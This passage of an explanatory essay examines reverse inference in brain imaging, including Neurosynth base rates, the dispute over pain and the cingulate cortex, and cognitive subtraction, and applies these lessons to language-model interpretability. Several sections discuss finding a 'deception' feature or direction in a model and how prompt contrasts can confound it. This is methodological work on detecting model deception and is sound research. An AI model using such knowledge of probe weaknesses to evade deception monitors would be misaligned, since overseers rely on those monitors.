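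To condition on the task for the "deception" feature, researchers would measure its activity in customer-service conversations with and without deception, instead of in a general collection of text. Poldrack's objection is weaker here because researchers can generate thousands of similar conversations, though they still need an independent way to tell which ones contain deception.

### Finding hypotheses and accepting them

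Calzavarini and Cevolani think the debate has confused two uses of reverse inference, both of which are kinds of abduction. In the weak use, activity is a reason to test a hypothesis, while in the strong use it is a reason to accept the hypothesis as the best available explanation of the activity.

Research on the striatum illustrates the weak form. Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues divided the striatum into five zones using Neurosynth, a database that automatically links terms in published papers to the brain locations those papers report. For each zone and term, they compared how often activity there was reported in papers that used the term and in papers that did not. The ventral striatum was associated with reward, as expected, but the posterior caudate was associated with working memory and arithmetic, and the anterior putamen with language and empathy. Pauli's team suggested that earlier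 researchers had missed these links because they concentrated on the cortex. The result gives researchers new hypotheses to test and more reason to doubt that activity somewhere in the striatum indicates reward.

Weak reverse inference can start from very slight evidence. In a study of 301 people, researchers examined how extra or missing sex chromosomes affect cortical thickness. They compared the pattern of effects with Neurosynth maps for 50 topics and kept every topic whose map had a correlation with it of at least 0.1 in either direction. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation, which is a poor basis for a conclusion but acceptable for choosing topics, such as emotion and attention, to investigate by other means.

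Defending reverse inference only as a source of leads works because it gives up most of what critics attacked. If a lead fails, researchers lose the time and money they spent testing it. The boundary between a lead and a conclusion is less clear in practice, since researchers choose leads partly for their plausibility, and Calzavarini and Cevolani accept that no sharp line exists. A paper can also present a lead in its results and treat it as established in its discussion.

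Strong reverse inference faces an objection that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised against inference to the best explanation. The best explanation considered may be only the best of a bad lot, because the true one was left out. Calzavarini and Cevolani see this problem in a 2015 dispute over pain and the cingulate cortex, in which the main comparison was between pain and just three other groups of terms. Machery's method is especially vulnerable because it compares only two hypotheses.

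Researchers also disagree about how to judge which explanation is best. Suppose activity raises the probability of attention from 0.50 to 0.55 and the probability of disgust from 0.02 to 0.10. Attention has the higher posterior probability, but disgust has a much larger Bayes factor (about 5.4, against 1.2 for attention). Calzavarini and Cevolani think it is too early to give up on strong reverse inference because neuroscientists have barely discussed which measure to use. Agreeing on a measure would make neuroscientists' rankings consistent, but the list of explanations they rank could still be incomplete.

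Reading a transcript because a feature labelled "deception" was active is weak reverse inference. Accepting that the model was deceptive is strong reverse inference, and it requires comparing that explanation with others, such as that the model was writing fiction or warning a customer about a scam.

### Networks of regions

Poldrack suggested that activity across several regions might be more selective than activity in one. Others, including Clark Glymour, Catherine Hanson and Klein, have since proposed moving reverse inference from single regions to networks. In *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, Klein argues that many cognitive functions share the same regions, so activity in one region gives only weak support to a theory. He would let a region's function depend on its context, and rejects looking for one very abstract function that covers everything the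 region does.

Activity across a network of regions may be stronger evidence for a process than activity in one region. Suppose two regions are each active in 50% of tasks that engage a process and 25% of tasks that do not, which gives each a Bayes factor of 2. If their activity is independent, both when the process is present and when it is absent, finding both active gives a factor of 4. Five such regions would give 32, which is strong evidence. But if the regions are always active together, the factor stays at 2 regardless of how many there are. Researchers group regions into a network largely because their activity rises and falls together, so multiplying the factors will often exaggerate the evidence.

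A combination of regions can also be more informative than multiplying the evidence from each region suggests. If one region is active in language and arithmetic, and another in language and music, activity in both points to language, even though neither region is selective. To use this, researchers need to know how often each combination occurs. Ten regions that are each active or inactive can form 1,024 combinations. The version of BrainMap that Poldrack used had 3,222 comparisons, or about three per combination.

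A network is not necessarily selective either. The default mode network, which includes the "emotion" regions identified by Greene's team, is also active in memory tasks. Quinlan and Cohen note that Klein himself considered the moral-judgment scans "an extremely weak test" of the two-process theory if the regions have no specific function. It is therefore reasonable to look for selectivity in networks instead, but researchers still have to measure it for each one.

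### Telling theories apart without naming a process

Richard Henson proposed a way to avoid the selectivity problem in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006), published alongside Poldrack's critique. He uses "forward inference" in a narrower sense than usual. Suppose two conditions differ in some process according to one theory but not another. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, Henson counts this as evidence for the first theory, regardless of which regions differ or what else activates them. The main assumption is that, within one experiment, the same process does not use different regions in different conditions.

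Henson's example is recognition memory. When people recognise a word from a list they saw earlier, they may remember details of seeing it or just know that it was on the list. According to single-process theories, these judgments differ only in the strength of the memory. According to dual-process theories, they draw differently on recollection and familiarity. Henson and colleagues found that part of the posterior cingulate was more active for remembered words, and part of the right lateral frontal cortex was more active for words people just knew.

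For a difference to count as qualitative, Henson requires an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the condition differs between regions. Two brain maps with different coloured patches are not enough, because one process working harder could push some regions over a statistical threshold and leave others just below it. One process could also produce an interaction by raising activity in one region while lowering it in another, so Henson also requires both regions to change in the same direction, relative to a baseline, in at least one condition. A crossover, with each region more active in a different condition, guards against the possibility that blood flow responds more strongly to neural activity in one region. The memory experiment met these requirements, with new words as its baseline.

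A later experiment by the same group, in which people rated their confidence that a word was old or new, changed how the result could be interpreted. If the right frontal region tracked memory strength, its activity should have changed steadily from confident "new" to confident "old" answers. Instead, it was highest when people were unsure, whether they answered "old" or "new". A single-process theorist could therefore say that memory varies only in strength, and that people do extra checking when the strength is close to their cut-off. Henson concludes that forward inference always depends on which theories are being compared. He adds that later studies generally favoured dual-process theories.

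The same limit appears in work on reasoning. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, reviewed four studies that compared deduction with induction, three of which used identical materials and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different activity, which Heit considers a good case for theories with two kinds of reasoning. He also extends Henson's method to any number of theories:

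$$P(T_1 \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid T_1)\,P(T_1)}{\sum_j P(R \mid T_j)\,P(T_j)}$$

Here $R$ is the imaging result and each $T_j$ is a theory. The formula again requires priors and a complete list of theories, so forward inference can also select the best of a bad lot.

In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, the psychologist Max Coltheart (2013) argues for a further condition. Imaging data that are consistent with a theory support it only if some other possible outcome would have been inconsistent with it. He calls ignoring this condition the "consistency fallacy". Heit's review contains a likely example. Some researchers expected activity in the right hemisphere if people reason with spatial mental models, and in the left if they apply logical rules. Yet one team suggested that left-sided activity might also fit mental models, because people have to understand the words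 of an argument. If activity on either side fits the mental-model theory, neither result supports that theory.

Under Henson's method, a qualitative difference counts against single-process theories. It is less clear what would count against a dual-process theory. If remembering and knowing had produced the same pattern, defenders of the dual-process theory could have replied that fMRI was too coarse to detect the difference, and Henson himself asks whether some processes are invisible to current imaging. To meet Coltheart's condition, they would have to say in advance how large a difference they expect and run an experiment sensitive enough to find it. Even then, the result could not decide between two theories that predict the same difference.

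Henson does not think forward inference can replace reverse inference, because researchers need reverse inference to connect processes across different experiments, and even to decide whether a second experiment has reproduced the pattern found in the first. A qualitative difference between remembering and knowing also doesn't show which process is responsible. To identify the process behind activity in the right frontal region, Henson's group ran an experiment that separated confidence from memory strength. They concluded that people were checking uncertain memories.

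## Base rates from the published literature: the dispute over pain and the cingulate cortex

To connect processes across experiments, as Henson wanted, researchers need to know how often a region is active in experiments of every kind. Poldrack took his figures from BrainMap, where experts annotate papers by hand. Kent, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurosynth Compose* that these experts could not keep pace with the literature. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, automates this work. In 2015, two psychologists used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, one of the most disputed regions of the brain, is selective for pain. Yarkoni rejected their conclusion, and much of the argument that followed was about which base rates belong in Poldrack's formula.

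### How Neurosynth works

Neurosynth builds a map for a term such as "pain" in four steps:

1. A program finds tables of coordinates in the web versions of articles and records each point as an activation.
2. It tags each article with the terms that the article uses often. In 2016 this meant more than once per 1,000 words, according to *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self in both the default network and right anterior insula?*, a study that used the database.
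3. It divides the articles into those with the tag "pain" and those without it.
4. At each point in the brain, it compares how often the two groups report activity.

The share of "pain" articles that report activity at a point estimates $P(A \mid X)$, and the share of other articles that do estimates $P(A \mid \bar{X})$. Both estimates are rough. According to Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the quality of individual entries is "quite low", and the maps look sensible only because the database is so large. The program does not distinguish increases in activity from decreases, and it identifies an article's coordinate system correctly only about 80% of the time. It also pools every comparison in an article, as Kent and colleagues point out, and gives the same tag to articles about physical pain and articles about the pain of rejection.

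Some regions, such as the insula, are active in many kinds of study, so they would stand out on a map of where pain studies most often report activity, and on the same map for almost any other term. Neurosynth offers two maps for each term. The "uniformity test" map shows where studies that use the term report activity more often than they would if activations were spread evenly through the brain's grey matter. The "association test" map shows where those studies report activity more often than other studies do, which corrects for regions like the insula. Both maps show Z-scores, which measure how surprising a difference would be if there were no real effect. Neurosynth's developers used to call them the "forward inference" and "reverse inference" maps, but now consider those names a mistake because a Z-score is not the probability of a process.

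Neurosynth can also calculate that probability, but this requires a prior for each term. Its makers chose 0.5 for every term, which reduces Poldrack's formula to

$$P(X \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid X)}{P(A \mid X) + P(A \mid \bar{X})} = \frac{B}{1 + B}$$

where $B$ is the Bayes factor. A posterior of 0.82 for "pain" therefore means that the Bayes factor is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. It does not mean that 82% of studies with activity at that point are about pain.

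### The case for pain

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, above the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Researchers have linked it to pain, executive control, detecting conflict between possible responses, and salience (how strongly something attracts attention). In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) argued that these claims relied on forward inference, and used Neurosynth to look for the best account of the region's function.

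Lieberman and Eisenberger began with 21 terms, grouped under pain, executive control, conflict and salience. In the uniformity maps, every term was associated with at least some activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. In the association maps, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were associated with activity across much of it.

Lieberman and Eisenberger then compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points. "Pain" had a significant Z-score at seven of them and "conflict" at one, while "executive" and "salience" had none. The highest Z-score for "pain" was 11.98, and none of the other three terms exceeded 6.67 anywhere in the brain. They also searched all of Neurosynth's psychological terms, and "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the only psychological phenomenon that researchers could reliably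 infer from activity in the region.

In 2003, Lieberman and Eisenberger had reported activity in this region when people were socially excluded, and inferred that social pain shares mechanisms with physical pain. That inference would be stronger if the region were selective for pain. But Yarkoni later pointed out that the 2003 activity was centred above the region as they defined it in 2015, at a point where Neurosynth has no significant association with "pain". Their 2015 paper cited a newer analysis of 33 rejection studies, in which the strongest response was at a point where "pain" was the leading term.

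### Strong evidence and strong associations

Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, objected that a Z-score measures how much evidence there is for an association, not how large the association is. Invented figures for three terms show the difference. In each case, 5% of 10,000 studies without the term report activity at some point in the brain:

| Studies with the term | Share of them with activity | Bayes factor | Z-score |
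|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 4 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 20% | 4 | 12.8 |
| 1,600 | 10% | 2 | 8.0 |

The term with 1,600 studies has nearly twice the Z-score of the term with 40, but activity multiplies its odds by a factor only half as large. Cao and Reimann give consumer researchers a similar warning. Neurosynth returned a Z-score of 5.39 for "reward" at a point in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is good evidence of an association but does not measure its strength.

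This objection only slightly weakens the comparison with the three rival terms. "Executive" appeared in 531 studies and "pain" in 410, so the number of studies cannot explain why "pain" had higher Z-scores than "executive". "Conflict" and "salience" appeared in 246 and 222 studies. If their associations with the region were as strong as pain's, having fewer studies would lower their Z-scores by only about a quarter.

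The choice of rival processes is a bigger problem. Lieberman and Eisenberger's main comparison left out several processes that other researchers attribute to the region, including fear, reward and the control of involuntary functions such as heart rate. Yarkoni found significant associations with all three in parts of the region. Calzavarini and Cevolani saw a risk of inferring the best of a bad lot because the list of rivals was so short.

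When Yarkoni ranks terms by posterior probability, with the prior still at 0.5, terms other than "pain" also come first at many points. At one point, "experiencing" had a posterior of 0.86, "pain" 0.82 and "empathic" 0.81. At others, the leading terms were "aversive", "abuse" and "dysregulation". These rankings are not very reliable either. Neurosynth includes terms that occur in as few as 20 studies, and for such a term one more study with activity changes the estimate of $P(A \mid X)$ by about five percentage points. Among more than 3,000 terms, some rare ones will come first by chance. Lieberman and Eisenberger had used Z-scores to avoid this problem. Yarkoni replies that a Z-score is not a substitute for an effect size, so researchers should instead withhold judgment on terms with too few studies.

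A better test compares two terms directly, using only studies that contain exactly one of them. When Yarkoni did this, pain studies reported activity in the region significantly more often than studies of emotion or touch, but not significantly more often than studies of salience, fear or involuntary functions. These comparisons usually included only a few hundred studies, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

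A database could exaggerate the association with pain because experimenters can reliably cause intense pain in a scanner, whereas the pictures they use to frighten or disgust people tend to have mild effects. Pain studies would therefore report activity in the region more often even if it were equally involved in pain and emotion. Adding more studies of the same kind would not correct this bias.

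### A prior of 0.5 or the share of published studies

Lieberman and Eisenberger replied on Lieberman's blog that they had asked whether the accumulated evidence supported a reverse inference, and had not meant to compare effect sizes. Yarkoni answered in *Still not selective* (2015) that a reverse inference is a claim about the probability of a process, and that calculating this probability requires a prior.

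One possible prior is the share of studies in the database that use a term, which Yarkoni calls the empirical prior. It was about 3.5% for "pain", 16% for "memory", 18% for "motor" and 2% for "fear". With this prior, the posterior for "pain" was no higher than 10% in most of the region and reached 15–20% only in the posterior insula. With a prior of 0.5, Yarkoni's map for "pain" showed posteriors of about 70–90% from the same brain data.

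The point where "pain" had a posterior of 0.82, and so a Bayes factor of 4.6, shows how much depends on this choice:

| Prior probability of pain | Posterior after activity |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (people only look at pictures) | 0.04 |
| 0.035 (the share of studies that use "pain") | 0.14 |
| 0.50 (Neurosynth's default) | 0.82 |
| 0.90 (the task almost certainly hurts) | 0.98 |

The empirical prior gives higher probabilities to terms that researchers study more. If activity at this point gave no information about "motor", the term's probability would stay at 18%, which is higher than the 14% for "pain". Yarkoni and colleagues therefore chose a prior of 0.5 for the website, which makes terms easier to compare. That prior is unrealistic, because if each of more than 3,000 terms had a probability of 0.5, the average article would use over 1,500 of them. Lieberman and Eisenberger also warned readers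 not to interpret a posterior of 0.82 as an 82% chance that a study concerned the term.

### What a posterior of 12% means

In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, calculated a posterior without relying on Neurosynth's terms. They chose one of the seven points where Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selectivity for pain, and found 647 studies, about 6% of the database, that reported activity within 8 mm of it. They then read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and recorded what each study was about. Pain was the topic of 12%. Half were about cognition, 20% were about social or emotional processes, and 19% were about bodily sensations, including pain. Wager and colleagues concluded that the region is not especially selective for pain.

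Lieberman and colleagues responded with *Reply to Wager et al.*, whose subtitle includes the phrases "hit rate-adjusted effects" and "fair priors". If a topic's hit rate is the share of its studies that report activity, it does not depend on how often researchers study the topic, whereas a posterior like the 12% does. Suppose a database holds 100,000 attention studies and 100 pain studies, and a region is active in 90% of the pain studies and 1% of the attention studies. Then only 90 of the 1,090 studies that report activity (8%) are about pain, although the region's hit rate is 90 times as high for pain as for attention.

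Both measures are useful because they answer different questions. Wager and colleagues asked how likely a published study is to be about pain, given that it reports activity at this point. Comparing hit rates shows how much more often the region is active in pain studies than in other studies. Comparing the 12% with the share of all studies that use the word "pain" gives a rough answer to the second question:

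$$\frac{0.12/0.88}{0.035/0.965} \approx 3.8$$

Activity near this point thus multiplies the odds of pain by nearly four. That is moderate evidence under Jeffreys' convention, and more than the 2.3 that Poldrack found for language in Broca's area. But 88% of the studies reporting activity near this point were about something other than pain. Wager and colleagues estimated about the same posterior probability for memory as for pain. Since 16% of all the studies use the word "memory", activity near this point slightly lowers the odds of memory.

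These factors are only approximate because the 12% comes from people judging what each study was about, while the 3.5% comes from a program counting words. Some articles that often use the word "pain" are about rejection, and some studies that inflicted pain may use "noxious" instead. If people had judged 2.5% of the whole database to be about pain, the factor would be 5.3, and at 5% it would be 2.6. The 12% is also uncertain because it represents only about 29 studies, from the first part of a list rather than a random sample.

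Whether the region counts as selective for pain depends on the definition. Lieberman and Eisenberger said they meant only that pain activates it more reliably than executive control, conflict or salience do, and that they could equally have written "preferentially activated." Their evidence supports that weaker claim. Yarkoni would call a region selective only if its association with all other readily available alternatives were negligible, and this region fails that standard because it is also associated with fear and reward. Under either definition, a Bayes factor of about four does not justify the stronger claim in Lieberman and Eisenberger's paper, that researchers can reliably infer pain from activity in the region.

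### What a literature can supply as a base rate

The published literature is a reasonable source for the base rate of activation, which limits how much observing activity in a region can raise the probability of any process. It can also provide rough estimates of $P(A \mid X)$, although researchers are more likely to report activity in regions where they expect to find it.

The 3.5% for "pain", like BrainMap's figure for language, is a poor estimate of the prior in a new experiment. Yarkoni notes that pain could be ten times as common in real life, and even an accurate real-life figure would not suit a particular task.

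The mix of studies in the literature still affects the result when the prior is set to 0.5, because $P(A \mid \bar{X})$ is an average over all the studies that are not about pain. Suppose a region is active in 20% of pain studies, 8% of movement studies and 4% of the rest. If movement makes up 18% of the studies that are not about pain, the Bayes factor for pain is about 4.2. If it makes up half of them, the factor falls to 3.3, even though the region's activation rate for each type of study is the same. Anyone who tests a network feature on a collection of texts must also choose how common each topic should be.

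### Later work on the region

In *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, Mouraux and Iannetti (2018) describe evidence that painless sounds and touches that are as salient as a painful stimulus produce very similar responses in a set of regions that includes the anterior cingulate. People who have been unable to feel pain since birth show nearly the same response. Comparing the terms "pain" and "salience" in Neurosynth does not separate the two, because painful stimuli attract attention whether or not an article uses the word "salience". Mouraux and Iannetti call for painless control stimuli that are equally unpleasant, attention-grabbing and relevant to behaviour.

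Neurosynth Compose, the platform that Kent and colleagues describe, makes it easier to include such controls in a review. It draws on a database of 37,648 studies and lets researchers select individual comparisons, such as painful against painless stimuli, instead of pooling every comparison in an article. The original Neurosynth site still groups studies by term and currently lists 516 of its 14,371 studies, or 3.6%, under "pain".

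In Silvestrini (2020), people did the Stroop task, which requires cognitive control, and then received painful stimuli. They felt more pain after a difficult version of the task. A pattern of activity in the anterior mid-cingulate cortex (another name for much of the disputed region) predicted how well they did the task. The same pattern reappeared during pain and predicted a larger increase in pain-related responses across the brain. Silvestrini concluded that pain and control depend on distinct networks that partly overlap there. If so, activity in this region during a painful task could come from the pain, the effort to control a response, or both.

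## Task contrasts and prompt contrasts: what subtraction assumes

Nearly all the activations in BrainMap and Neurosynth come from comparisons between conditions. Researchers who attribute the whole difference in signal to one process, such as pain, make an assumption about how mental processes combine. Psychologists had been making the same assumption for a century before brain scanning, and people who compare a network's activations on two sets of prompts make it too.

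### Donders's subtraction

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used subtraction to time mental processes. Phillips, in *Experimental Design*, a set of course slides on brain imaging, illustrates the method with three tasks:

1. Press a button when a light comes on.
2. Press the button if the light is green, but not if it is red.
3. Press the left button if the light is green and the right button if it is red.

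Task 2 adds telling the colours apart, and task 3 adds choosing between responses. If people average 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds on the three tasks (invented figures), it seems to follow that telling the colours apart takes 40 milliseconds and choosing a response takes 50.

This calculation assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. Course slides from the University of Rochester describe two problems. People sometimes took longer on task 2 than on task 3, which would mean that choosing a response takes negative time. This is probably because task 2 also involves a choice, between pressing and not pressing. People are also more prepared to move in task 1, where the response never varies, so some of the extra time in the harder tasks may come from slower movements.

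In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg developed an alternative to subtraction that keeps the task the same and varies its difficulty in several ways. Sternberg (2001), *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, treats two processes as separate modules if each can be changed without changing the other. If one manipulation slows only one stage of a task, and another slows only a different stage, the two delays should add up. *Timing the Brain*, a 2005 review, describes an experiment by Stanislas Dehaene in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. He varied whether the number was a digit or a word, how close it was to five, and which hand people answered with. Each change affected only the expected stage, and the delays added up. Processes can therefore combine as subtraction requires, but researchers have to test whether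 they do.

### Subtraction in the scanner

Most early brain imaging studies extended Donders's method. Researchers added a process to a task, subtracted the activity in the simpler task, and attributed the remaining activity to the added process. In *Modules and brain mapping*, a review of their own field's history, Friston and Price (2011) call this "our first misconception". The interpretation is correct only if the added process neither changes the existing processes nor brings in others.

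Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, show how even a simple contrast can fail. In one condition, people watch a series of pictures. In the other, they also press a button whenever a new picture appears. Subtracting the first condition from the second should isolate the planning and execution of a movement. But people who have to press a button will probably watch more closely for the next picture, so the difference will also include attention to the pictures. Poldrack and Yarkoni consider pure insertion demonstrably false in many cases, and perhaps in most.

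Four conditions are enough to test for one kind of failure. Let $R_0$ be a region's response in a baseline task, $R_A$ and $R_B$ its responses when the task also involves process A or process B, and $R_{AB}$ its response when the task involves both. Under pure insertion, adding B has the same effect whether or not A is present:

$$(R_{AB} - R_A) - (R_B - R_0) = 0$$

The left side is the interaction between A and B. In Phillips's example, people see either objects or colours, and either just view them or name them. Process A is recognising an object and process B is retrieving a name. These invented responses show how subtraction can go wrong in two regions:

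| | Recognition region | Naming region |
|---|---|---|
| View colours (baseline) | 10 | 10 |
| View objects (A) | 20 | 20 |
| Name colours (B) | 10 | 20 |
| Name objects (AB) | 35 | 20 |
| Effect of naming on objects (AB − A) | 15 | 0 |
| Effect of naming on colours (B − baseline) | 0 | 10 |
| Interaction | 15 | −10 |

Suppose the recognition region responds only to recognising objects, but people look at an object more carefully when they have to name it. A researcher who compares only viewing objects with naming them will find a difference of 15 and conclude that the region retrieves names. The colour conditions show that this conclusion is wrong, because naming a colour does not activate the region.

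The naming region responds only to retrieving names, but people silently name the objects even when told only to look. Naming objects minus viewing objects therefore gives 0, and the researcher misses the region. Worse, viewing objects minus viewing colours gives 10, so the region seems involved in recognising objects.

### An experiment on naming objects

In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) ran a test of this kind with positron emission tomography. Their factorial design combined object recognition with phonological retrieval (finding the sound of a name). Object recognition activated inferotemporal regions, on the lower part of the temporal lobe. Phonological retrieval did not activate these regions by itself, but it strongly changed the size of their response to object recognition. Pure insertion therefore failed in the same way as in the recognition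 region above.

Friston and colleagues concluded that the inferotemporal regions take part in phonological retrieval when people name objects. This is one possible reading, but in the invented example, the same pattern arose because people looked more carefully at objects they had to name. Phillips warns that retrieving a name may also make greater demands on object recognition. The interaction shows that the effects of the two processes do not simply add up. Finding out why would require a further experiment, such as having people inspect objects closely for some purpose other than naming them.

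Other experiments have found that effects are not always additive. *Are brain functions really additive* (1999) tested for the additivity that subtraction needs and did not find it. In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, a 2010 study of multitasking, people did arithmetic and typed text, each in an easy and a hard version. When both tasks were hard, activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. But this interaction was significant only when people also had to listen to something. The researchers' model also predicted an interaction in a prefrontal region, but they found none. Additivity in one region or situation is therefore weak evidence of additivity elsewhere.

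A zero interaction does not establish pure insertion either. Suppose having to press a button makes people pay more attention, which raises a region's activity by the same amount in every condition that requires a press. The interaction is then zero, but a researcher could still mistake the effect of attention for the effect of movement.

Measurement can also hide or create an interaction. Suppose that neurons respond at levels of 0, 4, 4 and 16 in the four conditions, an interaction of 8, but the scanner's signal is the square root of the neural response. The signals will be 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction will disappear. A different curve relating the signal to the neural response could create an interaction where the neurons show none. In his 2006 paper, Henson relied on crossover interactions to guard against some distortions of this kind. But in *A comment on Sternberg (2011)*, he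 argues that if both the measurement and the processes themselves can be nonlinear, even a crossover does not show that more than one module is involved.

The control condition can also cause the difference. In a news release from Case Western Reserve University, the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack rejects the assumption that activation comes from the additional processes a task triggers. For instance, the default mode network, which is less active during demanding tasks, tends to look active in a task that is easier than its control, even if the task engages no additional process.

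### Does subtraction presuppose its own conclusion?

Van Orden and Paap (1997), in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, raised a more basic objection. To choose two tasks that differ by one process, researchers need a correct theory of which processes each task involves. They must also assume that the mind consists of separate components that pass information in one direction. Van Orden and Paap call this logic circular because imaging was supposed to help discover those components.

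An article on the website of the radio station WVAS (2012) explains the objection with an experiment on rhyme. To isolate the judgment of whether two words rhyme, a researcher might subtract the activity of people who only perceive the words. This assumes that people perceive the words before judging them, and that judging doesn't influence perceiving. But people hear a sound more easily when they expect it, so someone listening for a rhyme may perceive the words differently.

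The philosopher Adina Roskies replied that Van Orden and Paap had identified real problems, but were wrong to say that subtraction is unfalsifiable and can't tell us anything about the nature of the mind. William Bechtel had answered a similar objection from the psychologist William Uttal. According to Aktunc's *Productive Theory-Ladenness in fMRI*, Bechtel accepts that proposals about the mind's components are hypothetical and that many turn out to be wrong. Other sciences also start with a guess about how a system divides into parts and revise it later. The important question is whether imaging can support some of these proposals and count against others.

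The 1996 experiment is good evidence for Roskies's position on falsifiability. Friston and colleagues assumed that recognising an object and retrieving its name are separate processes, and their results ruled out the simplest account of how the two combine, which a circular method could not have done.

The objection applies more strongly to the names researchers give the processes. An interaction test compares four tasks, and its result would be the same whether researchers called the difference between naming and viewing "phonological retrieval", "attention" or "speech planning". Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. They point out that the phrase contains the theoretical claim that the task isolates a process called working memory. Other researchers had seriously questioned that claim for one popular version, the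 N-back task.

Klein, in *Brain regions as difference-makers*, proposes a more modest interpretation, in which contrasts give evidence about which regions make a difference to a psychological process rather than show where the brain carries out a function. The inferotemporal regions could then matter for naming without being where the brain stores or retrieves names. This interpretation would also weaken the second premise of Poldrack's schema, because "area Z was active when process X was at work" would no longer imply that carrying out X is area Z's function.

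### Factorial, parametric and conjunction designs

Factorial designs, which combine every level of one factor with every level of another, have become standard. Friston and Price wrote in 2011 that every design their unit had used for nearly a decade had at least two factors. These designs give the interaction and also the main effect of each factor, which is its average effect across the levels of the other. In the table above, the main effect of naming on the recognition region is 7.5, the average of 15 for objects and 0 for colours. Neither effect is close to 7.5, so main effects are informative mostly when the interaction is small.

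In a parametric design, researchers vary one quantity in several steps, such as the number of items people must remember, and look for brain regions whose activity changes with it. They don't need a baseline task that differs from the target task in only one process, but they do need what Poldrack and Yarkoni call "pure modulation", the assumption that nothing else changes with the quantity. People who have to remember more items may also try harder, or become upset as they start to fail.

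Conjunction designs look for activity common to several pairs of tasks that share one difference. In Price and Friston (1997), *Cognitive Conjunction*, people named words, objects, letters or colours. All four kinds of naming activated parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes, the left thalamus and the middle of the cerebellum. An effect that depends on seeing an object cannot explain activity that also occurs when people name colours, so a conjunction does not require pure insertion in each pair. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, recommend combining conjunctions, which show what tasks have in common, with interactions, which show what is specific to each.

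But the process of interest must still be the only process that differs in every pair. If naming anything takes more effort than the control task, a conjunction will include regions that respond to effort. Using a variety of controls, as Jones and colleagues suggest, helps only if the controls do not all share a flaw.

### Subtracting one set of prompts from another

Researchers who study language models often compare two sets of prompts. Suppose the prompts in set $P$ contain deception and those in set $Q$ do not. The researchers run each prompt $p$ through the model, record the activations $h(p)$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the averages:

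$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} h(q)$$

For a single neuron, $\Delta$ measures how much more active the neuron is on deceptive prompts. For a whole layer, it is a list of numbers, which researchers often treat as the direction that represents deception. Researchers also use similar contrasts in localizer experiments, a method borrowed from neuroscience, to choose which units of a model to study.

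The difference includes every property that is more common in one set than in the other. As a simplification, suppose that each property $k$ adds a fixed amount $v_k$ to the activation of any prompt that has it. If a share $P_k$ of the prompts in $P$ and a share $Q_k$ of those in $Q$ have the property, then

$$\Delta = \sum_k (P_k - Q_k)\, v_k$$

Suppose deception adds 1 to a neuron's activation and fiction adds 5. All the prompts in $P$ are deceptive and none in $Q$ are, but 80% of $P$ is fiction, compared with 20% of $Q$. The neuron's average activation is $1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4$ higher on $P$ than on $Q$, and three quarters of that difference comes from fiction. Running more prompts from the same two sources would make the estimate more precise, but it would not reduce the share due to fiction.

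Differences in topic, format or length can cause the same problem. Poldrack and Yarkoni note that the fMRI signal adds up over time, so a region that stays active for longer during a task will look more strongly active. In a language model, if the deceptive prompts are longer, their last token comes later and its activations draw on more text. A component that responds to position or to the amount of preceding text will then seem to respond to deception.

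This formula assumes that the effects of properties add up, but the design of language models suggests that they often will not. Most of these models process text from left to right, and the activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it. Adding a clause to a prompt therefore leaves the activations before the clause unchanged, but can change how the model processes everything after it.

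Strictly speaking, pure insertion is impossible for an attention head unless an added token receives no weight, because the weights the head assigns to the available tokens always sum to 1. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two tokens, and someone inserts a third token that receives a weight of 0.2. If nothing else changes, the original weights shrink to 0.48 and 0.32. The head then carries forward less information from the original tokens, even if the new one is irrelevant to the task.

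Neurons can also produce interactions. Suppose a neuron is active only when its total input exceeds 5, and a deceptive statement and a customer-service setting each contribute 3. Neither activates the neuron alone, but together they give it an activation of 1. The neuron therefore looks selective for deception when deceptive replies to customers are contrasted with honest ones, but it does not respond at all when the contrast is between deceptive and honest news stories.

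Blood flow cannot distort an interaction measured in a neural network, and researchers can easily run all four conditions of a factorial design. But they cannot assume that a model does only the task in the prompt. Just as people silently name objects they are only supposed to view, a model told to repeat a statement may also process whether it is true.

### Prompt contrasts that picked up something else

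A well-known early failure involved contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 for finding out what a model treats as true. Researchers complete each question with two opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no". They then train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to give the two versions opposite and confident scores. Since only one answer can be true, they hoped the probe would separate true answers from false ones.

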